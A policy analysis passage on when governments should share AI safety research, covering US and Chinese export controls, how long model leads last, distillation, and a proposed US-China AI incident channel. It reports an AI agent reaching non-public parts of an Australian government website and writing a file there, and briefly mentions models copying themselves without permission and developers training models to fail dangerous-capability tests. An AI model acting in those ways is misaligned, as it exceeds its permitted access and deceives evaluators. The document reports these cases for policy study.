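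These figures don't show how much capability a particular safety technique adds. A high positive correlation is a reason for suspicion, because a technique may raise the safety score just by making the model more capable. But the strong negative correlation for biological weapons only means that more capable models tend to know more about the subject. A technique that removed only this knowledge would raise the safety score without making the model more capable.

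The choice of measure also matters. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Across chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. An expert who knew only that a technique "improves calibration" could not tell whether it also made models more accurate.

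The models in that study are now old, but later work finds a similar mixture. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept 48 for their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to each other. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. The results held when they separated models released before October 2024 from later ones. They also found that the way a test is scored can matter more than its subject. Tests judged by an AI model tend to rank models in a similar order, whatever their subject.

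Tests of AI agents, which act instead of just answering questions, give less stable results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used one test, R-Judge, in which models decide whether records of agents' actions are safe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test when mistakes on both safe and unsafe records counted, but 0.16 when only mistakes on safe records counted. That second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

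Because there is no general figure for how much safety research adds to a model's capabilities, a government would have to test the technique it wants to share, preferably on a model like the recipient's. Such tests take time, so laboratories should run them on likely remedies before an emergency.

### Three examples

Two governments might agree on a definition of the AI incidents they must report to each other, such as any case in which a model copies itself to an outside computer without permission. Sharing this definition is very unlikely to advance AI in general or help a rival catch up, because it contains no information about how to build a better model. The risk comes from the discussion around it. To explain why a threshold should be low, an official may want to describe an incident that never became public, and a very precise threshold may reveal what a laboratory's monitoring can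 detect. A partner could also press for wording that leaves out its own failures. The governments can limit these problems by using invented cases and publishing the text. Such a definition is one of the easiest results to share, and it also suits unofficial dialogues.

A test for biological-weapons knowledge may contain questions, correct answers, instructions for getting the best performance out of a model, and a score that counts as dangerous. The instructions could help a rival get more out of its own models on other tasks. The questions and answers may show which steps in making a weapon are difficult and how to get past them. A developer could also use the test to track its progress toward a dangerous model, or make a model look safe by training it to fail these questions while leaving related knowledge intact.

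A test's score and a general description of its method are much safer to share than its questions. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes exchanging, among other things, testing protocols for models that could make biological weapons easier to create. This is compatible with the caution of Bucknall and colleagues if officials explain how they run such a test but keep its contents secret. The drawback is that the other side then has to trust that the questions are good. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure computing environments that keep test data private. These might let one country run its test on another's model without sharing the questions.

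To make a model **refuse dangerous requests**, a developer can train it on examples of such requests followed by refusals, or add a separate filter that checks requests and answers. These methods don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of work that Bucknall and colleagues rate. They probably add little general ability, since Desai and colleagues found that refusal was not just another measure of capability. But Desai and colleagues also found that models which refuse more of the harmful requests tend to refuse more of the harmless ones too. A method that avoids this would make a product more useful and might let a rival release a model it had been holding back.

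The details are sensitive in other ways. The training examples may amount to a list of dangerous ideas, and someone who knows exactly how a filter works can look for ways around it. The same training can also make a model refuse to discuss politics, which a government might want for reasons unrelated to safety.

Refusal training adds less safety if the recipient makes its models' weights public, because a few dozen steps of training on harmful data can often undo the protections, as the 2025 Singapore Consensus reports. MacCarthy and Schonander describe almost all Chinese models as open source, so refusal training alone would do little to stop people from misusing them. Bengio and colleagues consider careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. But a good filter for weapons knowledge has to specify what to catch, so sharing it could reveal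 more than sharing the refusal training method would.

### When withholding becomes costly

A government deciding whether to share a result can compare the expected benefit with the lasting loss if the rival keeps using what it learns. The expected benefit is the harm that sharing could prevent, multiplied by the chance that the result arrives in time and works. An emergency can make this benefit far larger while barely changing the loss. The loss may also be smaller than it looks, because a secret is valuable only until the rival discovers it independently. Bengio and colleagues put freely downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that many capability results don't stay exclusive for long.

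Some results are still more worth sharing than others. Countries can safely discuss how to define a reportable incident, but negotiating the definition while a system is out of control would waste time. The work that Bucknall and colleagues consider easiest is useful in an emergency mostly if countries have finished it beforehand. During the first days, engineers need to know what went wrong and how to block it, which is harder to share safely.

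Haste also increases the risk that a partner will do harm. Bucknall and colleagues suggest open development and rewards for finding flaws as protection against backdoors, but looking for flaws takes time. A government might even exaggerate an emergency to obtain research it could not get otherwise. A country asked for help should therefore want evidence of the danger, and a country receiving a remedy should want to inspect it before installing it everywhere.

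Sharing only part of a result can reduce these risks, just as a report of an attempted biological attack can leave out the step that the model solved. If one request makes several companies' models dangerous, the company that discovers this can share a rule that blocks the request and keep its general method for training refusals private.

The same approach can work for cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. It gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences, and the project later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations were Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander support talks with China but would exclude access to American models from them. The makers of the affected software can still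 send fixes to Chinese users without giving them the model that found the flaws.

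## What secrecy protects and what the law forbids

A secret loses its value once a rival finds, copies or steals it, so an owner who shares a result gives up, at most, the time it would otherwise have stayed exclusive. Nobody has measured that time for single results. Several groups have measured something close to it for whole models, namely how long other developers take to match a score the leader has already reached.

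### How long a lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. From 2023 to late 2025, every model at the top of this index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones.

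The newest figures, from December, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open model. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and the gap grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead may be longer.

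Other measures give different estimates of the gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reports, but a few points near the top of a test can take months to gain. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can handle. Closed models manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which puts open models about 4.4 months behind.

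A general score can also hide large differences in a particular skill. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at its launch by Raschka's measure. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% when the British and American AI safety institutes tested its hacking ability in July 2026, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave each model a known software flaw and asked it to build a complete attack. K3.1 Pro caught up quickly, and the British AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about equal to Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

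On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 by mid-July but still reserved the stronger Mythos 5 for approved American users. On November 4 anyone in the world could download a Chinese model that does about as well on those three networks. Secrecy had delayed public access to that level of performance by roughly five months. Software makers can fix a lot of flaws in that time, though the delay may disappoint a government hoping for a lasting advantage. The AI Security Institute likewise treats the gap as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed developer's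 protections.

### How results reach a rival

A laboratory can learn a rival's result most easily by reading about it. In January 2025 DeepSeek published how it had trained its R1 model to reason, and within days a team at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model for about $30. Leading laboratories have since become more guarded. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months. Competitors can learn that something is possible even from a paper that omits the method, which saves them from searching in the wrong place.

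Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs. California, where many of the leading laboratories are, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. An engineer who leaves may not take documents, but she will remember which experiments failed, and papers seldom report those. Moves across borders are common too. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI and in 2025 became chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies.

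Open weights let others run and alter a model, but don't fully show them how to build the next one. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included a full account of the training data. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Those files described how to build the machines, but stealing a frontier model's weights would give a thief the finished model at once.

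A company can also use distillation, which means training its own "student" model on the answers of a rival's. Suppose the rival's model, the "teacher", gives three possible next words in a sentence probabilities p of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them probabilities q of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ p log q,

which is 0.99 at the start and falls to its minimum, 0.80, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. An outside customer usually sees only the words that the teacher picks, not the probabilities, so a company that wants to distil a rival's model has to collect an enormous number of answers. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

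Distillation trains one model to imitate another. It doesn't reveal how the developer trained the original, and the copy may learn the original's skills but not its refusals. It appeals most to companies with few chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A gap between two models therefore reflects chips and money as well as secrets, so a rival that learned every secret might still be behind.

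### Months against days

Suppose a result is worth v a day to its owner while it stays secret, and that it would stay secret for T days if the owner didn't share it. An owner who shares it after t days loses v(T − t). If T is 93 and t is 60, the owner loses 33 days of advantage.

This formula leaves out the length of the emergency because the recipient keeps the result afterwards. But withholding is more harmful in a short emergency, because the country that needs a remedy can get it only from whoever owns it. In a longer one, the country may have time to read about the remedy, hire someone who knows it or work it out.

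Speed matters for the law as well. A permit that takes a month to obtain is a prohibition if the emergency lasts three days.

### Classification and export controls

An American researcher who wants to send a result to a colleague in China first has to know whether it is classified. Under Executive Order 13526, of 2009, the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and only if disclosure could damage national security. The order also excludes basic research with no clear relation to national security. A discovery that a company makes with its own money is therefore usually unclassified, however dangerous it may be, though a government agency's tests of the company's model can be secret. The Atomic Energy Act is stricter about nuclear weapons. It treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and this could apply to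 a chatbot's answer.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, which cover software and technical information as well as goods, so an email or a phone call can be an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, anyone who reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, even in conversation, has exported it to that person's country. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, but a Chinese engineer on a work visa may need a licence to read the same material as her American colleague.

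Two exclusions keep most science out of this system. The first exempts information that is already public or that its author makes available to everyone without restriction. The second exempts the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. University scientists generally qualify for the second exclusion, but company researchers often don't because their employers decide what they may publish.

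A researcher sharing a controlled technique in an emergency needs a licence to send it privately to a laboratory in Beijing, but may not need one to post it publicly on the internet. If the technique would also help attackers, the law makes public posting easier even though it is more dangerous.

Most knowledge about AI isn't on the control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of certain advanced closed models (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025), but the government never enforced the control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the category disappeared in November 2026. Exporting weights can still require a licence if the recipient is on a government blacklist or would use them for weapons. The government can also restrict a particular model within days of its release, as the order about Fable and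 Mythos shows.

### Sanctions, grants and the science agreement

The Treasury Department's sanctions forbid dealings with listed people and companies, and with almost everyone in a few countries such as Iran, but they don't cover China as a whole. The underlying law protects the exchange of "information or informational materials", but the Treasury limits this protection to existing works. An American may send a finished paper to Tehran, but would probably need permission to write a custom repair for an Iranian hospital. The Commerce Department keeps its own blacklist, the Entity List, and added Zhipu to it in January 2025. An American company generally needs a licence to send Zhipu anything that export controls cover, but not to send it published research.

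Researchers with federal grants face further conditions. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of what it calls malign foreign talent recruitment programmes from federally funded projects, and applicants must disclose their foreign posts and funding. Under White House guidelines from 2024, universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run security programmes that cover foreign travel and export controls. A scientist who has seen colleagues investigated over an undisclosed connection may decide against a telephone call to Shanghai, even though none of these rules forbids it.

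A stricter rule applies to some government scientists. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in 2011 and has kept renewing, bars NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China, with two exceptions. Congress can specifically authorise the work, or the agency can certify to Congress 30 days in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. The president's science advisers, who would be obvious people to coordinate a response to an AI emergency, are therefore among the least free to talk to their Chinese counterparts.

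Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China science and technology agreement in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and that December the two governments renewed it for five years from the date of the lapse. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds protections for visiting researchers and rules about sharing data on equal terms. American and Chinese agencies can use it to study earthquakes together, but not to study how an AI system escapes its operators' control. The exclusion leaves universities and companies without an official framework for such work, but doesn't forbid them to do it.

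### When competitors talk

Companies also have to consider competition law, even within one country. Engineers who tell a competitor about a dangerous fault take little legal risk. Executives who agree with a competitor to delay their next models take much more risk, because courts may see this as an agreement to restrict supply. In an emergency, responding to a fault can involve both kinds of contact, for example if the only safe response is for every company to switch off the same feature.

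American companies used to rely on official guidelines for collaboration between competitors, but the two federal competition agencies withdrew them in December 2024. A 2015 law protects companies that exchange information about cyberattacks, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and at first revived it only until the end of January 2026. A company's lawyers may therefore have to check whether the law is in force before they let engineers share such information.

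### The Chinese gates

Chinese researchers face many of the same obstacles. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological matters that affect national security. The Export Control Law of 2020 applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation gives controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside China, so it resembles the American deemed-export rule. China also keeps a catalogue of restricted technologies, which has included personalised recommendation and some interactive AI since 2020. A company must obtain a provisional permit before it starts serious negotiations to export any of these technologies.

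Data is harder to move out of China than out of the United States. "Important data" may leave China only after a security assessment, which the internet regulator has 45 working days to complete. Records of how an AI system failed at a Chinese power company could well count as important. A separate law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

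### Who can open a gate quickly

| Gate | Way through in an emergency | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US classification | Disclosure to people without clearance, to meet an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland | The head of the agency, or someone the head appoints |
| US export controls | Faster handling of a licence application, or a general licence that anyone may use | BIS |
| US sanctions | A general licence | The Treasury |
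| Wolf Amendment | No emergency clause | Congress, or the agency itself after consulting the FBI and with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| US-China science agreement | None for AI; the governments would need a separate arrangement | The two governments |
| US competition law | A supervised agreement between companies under the Defense Production Act, or a quick official opinion | The president or a delegate, with the attorney general; the Justice Department for an opinion |
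| Chinese data rules | An exemption for personal information needed abroad to protect life, health or property, but not for important data | Nobody has to approve it in advance |
| Chinese technology controls | A licence | The commerce authorities |

Some of these officials have acted fast before. The Treasury issued a general licence for relief three days after the February 2023 earthquake in Syria. Commerce put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and four days later it issued a temporary licence that, among other things, let Americans keep telling Huawei about security flaws in its products. Early in the Covid pandemic, the Justice Department promised to give companies an opinion on joint projects within seven days. Action under the Defense Production Act was slower, and the government's agreement with companies on pandemic supplies took effect only in August 2020.

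American export rules already contain one exemption that engineers can use immediately, without anyone's permission. Controls on the technology behind hacking tools don't apply to "cyber incident response", which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for fixing it. But the exemption was written for hacking tools, and it would not cover other controlled technology if an AI system got out of control without using such tools. The Commerce Department could draft a similar exemption for AI incidents in advance, limited to what the recipient needs to stop the harm.

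### The chip rule of November 19, 2026

On November 19, 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, two months after agreeing to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the risks of AI and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The same day, a new American rule took effect that makes it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips.

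The United States already required a licence to supply such chips to a Chinese company or its subsidiaries anywhere in the world. But a Chinese developer could still rent time on chips that someone else owned, for instance in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) partly closes this route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

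Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that work together as one. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company. BIS decides on applications from data centres with Chinese customers case by case.

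The rule doesn't restrict warnings, incident reports or safety techniques, but it could matter in an emergency if a Chinese company needed foreign computers to test a remedy or run a medical model. BIS exempts systems that recommend products and posts to customers because it sees no comparable threat in them.

American policy had moved the other way in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the bureau's presumption of denying companies licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. Unexpectedly, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury's head, Scott Bessent, has also called for prompt warnings through the new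 incident channel, so at least in Washington, the same people support both restricting China and talking to it.

It is less certain whether Beijing agrees. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug but no settlement over chips, and the analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the relationship. China has suspended useful talks over unrelated disputes before: climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024, over American weapons sales to the island. One friendly meeting is weak evidence that an AI channel would survive a worse dispute.

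### The case for restriction, and a reply

Supporters of restriction can accept that secrets leak within months. To them, leaks make chips more important, because nobody can copy a chip by reading a paper or questioning a model. A company with a tenth of the computing power gets a weaker system from the same training method, so control over chips limits what a rival can do with anything it learns. BIS argues that advanced models could help a hostile state develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyberattacks and steal algorithms. Chinese companies cannot credibly promise to keep a shared result from their government, because a 2017 law obliges them to assist its intelligence work. Withholding too much is also easier to correct than sharing too much, because a government can release a result later but cannot take it back.

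That last point is weaker in an emergency, when waiting even a day may be too late. The rest of the argument is strong for chips, weights and new training methods, but much weaker for a warning or a rule that blocks one dangerous request. Supporters of tight controls can recognise this too. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the United States to keep the largest possible lead, wrote that even harsher export controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", as MacCarthy and Schonander report. He would keep export controls and AI safety in separate talks.

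Some former officials argue that talks are themselves a security measure. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She reasons that Americans who talk to Chinese officials learn where China's AI is heading, how it gets there and what has gone wrong. A government that knows only what its rival publishes may prepare for the wrong emergency.

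Chu was defending talks, not the transfer of research, and both sides learn from talks. She also said that talks help Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read that too, and if they expect the Americans to be looking for weaknesses, they have good reason to keep quiet about their own failures, which engineers would most need to know about in an emergency.

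## Warning another country of an AI incident

A warning gives away less than anything else a country could share about AI, but it can easily arrive too late. Someone has to notice that a system has done something wrong, decide that a foreign government should know, and send a message. Someone in the other country then has to read the message, answer it, and keep in touch until the danger is over. A delay at any step delays all the later ones.

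In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the warning that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The news took three months to reach the prime minister's office, even though Australia and the United States are allies, OpenAI admitted what had happened, and the company found no sign that its agent had seen anyone's personal records.

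### The Australian case, step by step

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the website | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | At most 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
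| About September 19 | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

The prime minister's office took 92 days to find out. OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83 days, a delay that a better hotline between governments would not have shortened.

A developer has records of what its agents do, but it may not discover an incident until someone reviews them. OpenAI had told this agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health system. OpenAI found the incident only later, in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Some incidents leave no trace in a developer's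 records. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) mentions state-run influence campaigns that only intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered.

The company first decides whether to warn another country, and then a ministry decides if the warning is to go from one government to another. Both need to know who is affected, how badly, and whether the system is still active. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12 and waited another 29 days.

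The email was quite good. It described the weakness, listed what the agent had read and said it had created a small test file on the server. It also covered what OpenAI had looked for and not found, such as access to patient records, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. OpenAI's public statement mentioned only "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Albanese said that the agent had written files to the server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) called this the least independently supported part of the story, but OpenAI had already told his government about the test file in writing.

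OpenAI sent the email to a Services Australia inbox where members of the public report security flaws. The agency checked it once a day, and nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours. AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that Albanese complained about the choice of a public inbox. OpenAI could have telephoned, but the agency could also have given developers an address that someone watches day and night.

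A recipient has to check a warning before acting on it, so its first reply only needs to confirm receipt, name the person in charge and ask the most urgent questions. Services Australia began its checks after a weekend. It confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the case reached the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which seems an obvious place to ask about a misbehaving agent, heard about the case as late as the prime minister's office did.

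Follow-up means sending corrections, agreeing on what to publish and checking whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Agreeing on an announcement date would have solved this problem. Reports in July 2026 had already described OpenAI models reaching systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during evaluations, and in September OpenAI also disclosed unexpected behaviour on American government websites, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports.

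### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The same message would have to cross a much wider political gap between the United States and China. Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides published separate accounts and held no second round while Biden was president.

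Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks would also begin, probably within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Elmgren and Koh think both governments had become more worried. They attribute the change in Washington to Anthropic's Mythos model, and point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi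 achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

On September 20, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Leaving out export controls was probably wise because, according to Elmgren and Koh, China has demanded concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements of this kind.

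Xi then came to Washington, and by September 26 both governments had published what they had agreed. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the Chinese one in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews quotes the two passages together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They match almost word for word, with these differences:

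| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it. This difference matters to anyone deciding whether an event falls under the agreement. A crash involving a driverless taxi is plainly an AI incident, but an American official might doubt that it is an SI incident. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, perhaps the New York talks that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21.

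The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to tell each other how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) adds that the countries would use the new channel to send prompt alerts about their own models. China's published text mentions neither the testing practices nor a duty to be prompt. Bessent also said that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, according to Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026).

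Limiting warnings to a country's own models could leave a gap. If criminals in a third country altered a downloaded copy of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and lost control of it, Beijing could reasonably say the model was no longer China's. If American officials noticed the problem first, their warning would be about a model that wasn't American, which Bessent's description doesn't clearly cover.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced in an interview that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this as one of the trip's main achievements and doesn't mention the incident channel. Bessent also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

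It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. EconoTimes reported on November 17 that the governments had announced no separate date for it. The Shenzhen meeting may have served as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue, but that meeting was for leaders, not the people who would have to run the channel. The governments also had not published who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what the recipient of an alert should do. EconoTimes cites a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article in which Christopher LaRoche worries that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The two leaders next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

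### What should set off a warning

Suppose that a warning costs its sender k, in embarrassment and leaked information. If the danger is real, which has probability p, the warning prevents harm H in the other country. The two countries together are better off with the warning if pH is greater than k, or

p > k/H.

But a sender may care less about harm abroad than about what it stands to lose by warning. If it counts foreign harm at a fraction w of its full value, it will warn only when p > k/(wH). With k = 1, H = 50 and w = 0.1, a warning is worth sending once the chance of danger exceeds 2%, but the sender stays silent until it exceeds 20%. The numbers are made up, but the bias is real, and it is the main reason to agree on a threshold in advance. A sender that stays silent above the threshold then breaks a promise, so it has more to lose if it is found out.

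Gomez and Machado, who worked with a taskforce of the organisation Arcadia Impact, propose eight checks to make in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it of a kind the framework covers? Military use, for example, is excluded.
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
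4. Should it be judged alone or as part of a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale with five levels?
6. If the harm is below the threshold, do countries still need to work together to contain it?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible, with effects in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a risk other developers or countries haven't dealt with?

The third check matters most in an emergency. Someone who steals a model's weights may not use them for weeks, and the developer may never see the result. A rule that waits for confirmed harm gives the thief time to act before anyone is warned. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, for example, counts stolen weights as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also normally gives developers 15 days to report. Gomez and Machado also criticise rules based only on single events, since thousands of small harms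 may add up to a large one. They likewise criticise thresholds written in legal language that a duty officer could not apply quickly in the middle of the night.

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident more narrowly, as a single event in which an AI system endangers life or property so badly that it requires "an urgent large-scale response". The Australian case would not qualify, because nobody was in danger and a small team could fix the website. It would probably count as a near miss under Gomez and Machado's framework, since other developers' agents might do the same thing elsewhere. If a channel carried every such case, its staff could miss a serious alarm among the minor ones. But a channel reserved for catastrophes might go unused for years, and its staff would have no practice when an emergency came. The two governments could avoid both problems by sending near misses in a weekly summary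 and keeping the urgent line for events that meet Elmgren and Koh's definition.

### Three designs compared

Elmgren and Koh propose the channel itself. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also from IAPS, proposes a larger forum around such a channel. The forum is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss how to prevent accidents between their ships and aircraft.

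| | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren | Gomez and Machado |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they propose | A line for urgent notices | A standing forum that agrees on definitions, shares information, sets notification procedures and reviews incidents | A test for deciding when to escalate |
| Members | The United States and China | The United States and China | Any countries |
| Who runs it | Civilian agencies | A coordinating group, with subgroups that include officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists | Whoever has to judge the incident |
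| Military AI | Outside, as are attacks that one state blames on another | Inside, partly through existing defence channels | Outside |
| Obligations | None; each side decides what to send | Regular meetings and agreed procedures | Depends on the rules that adopt it |

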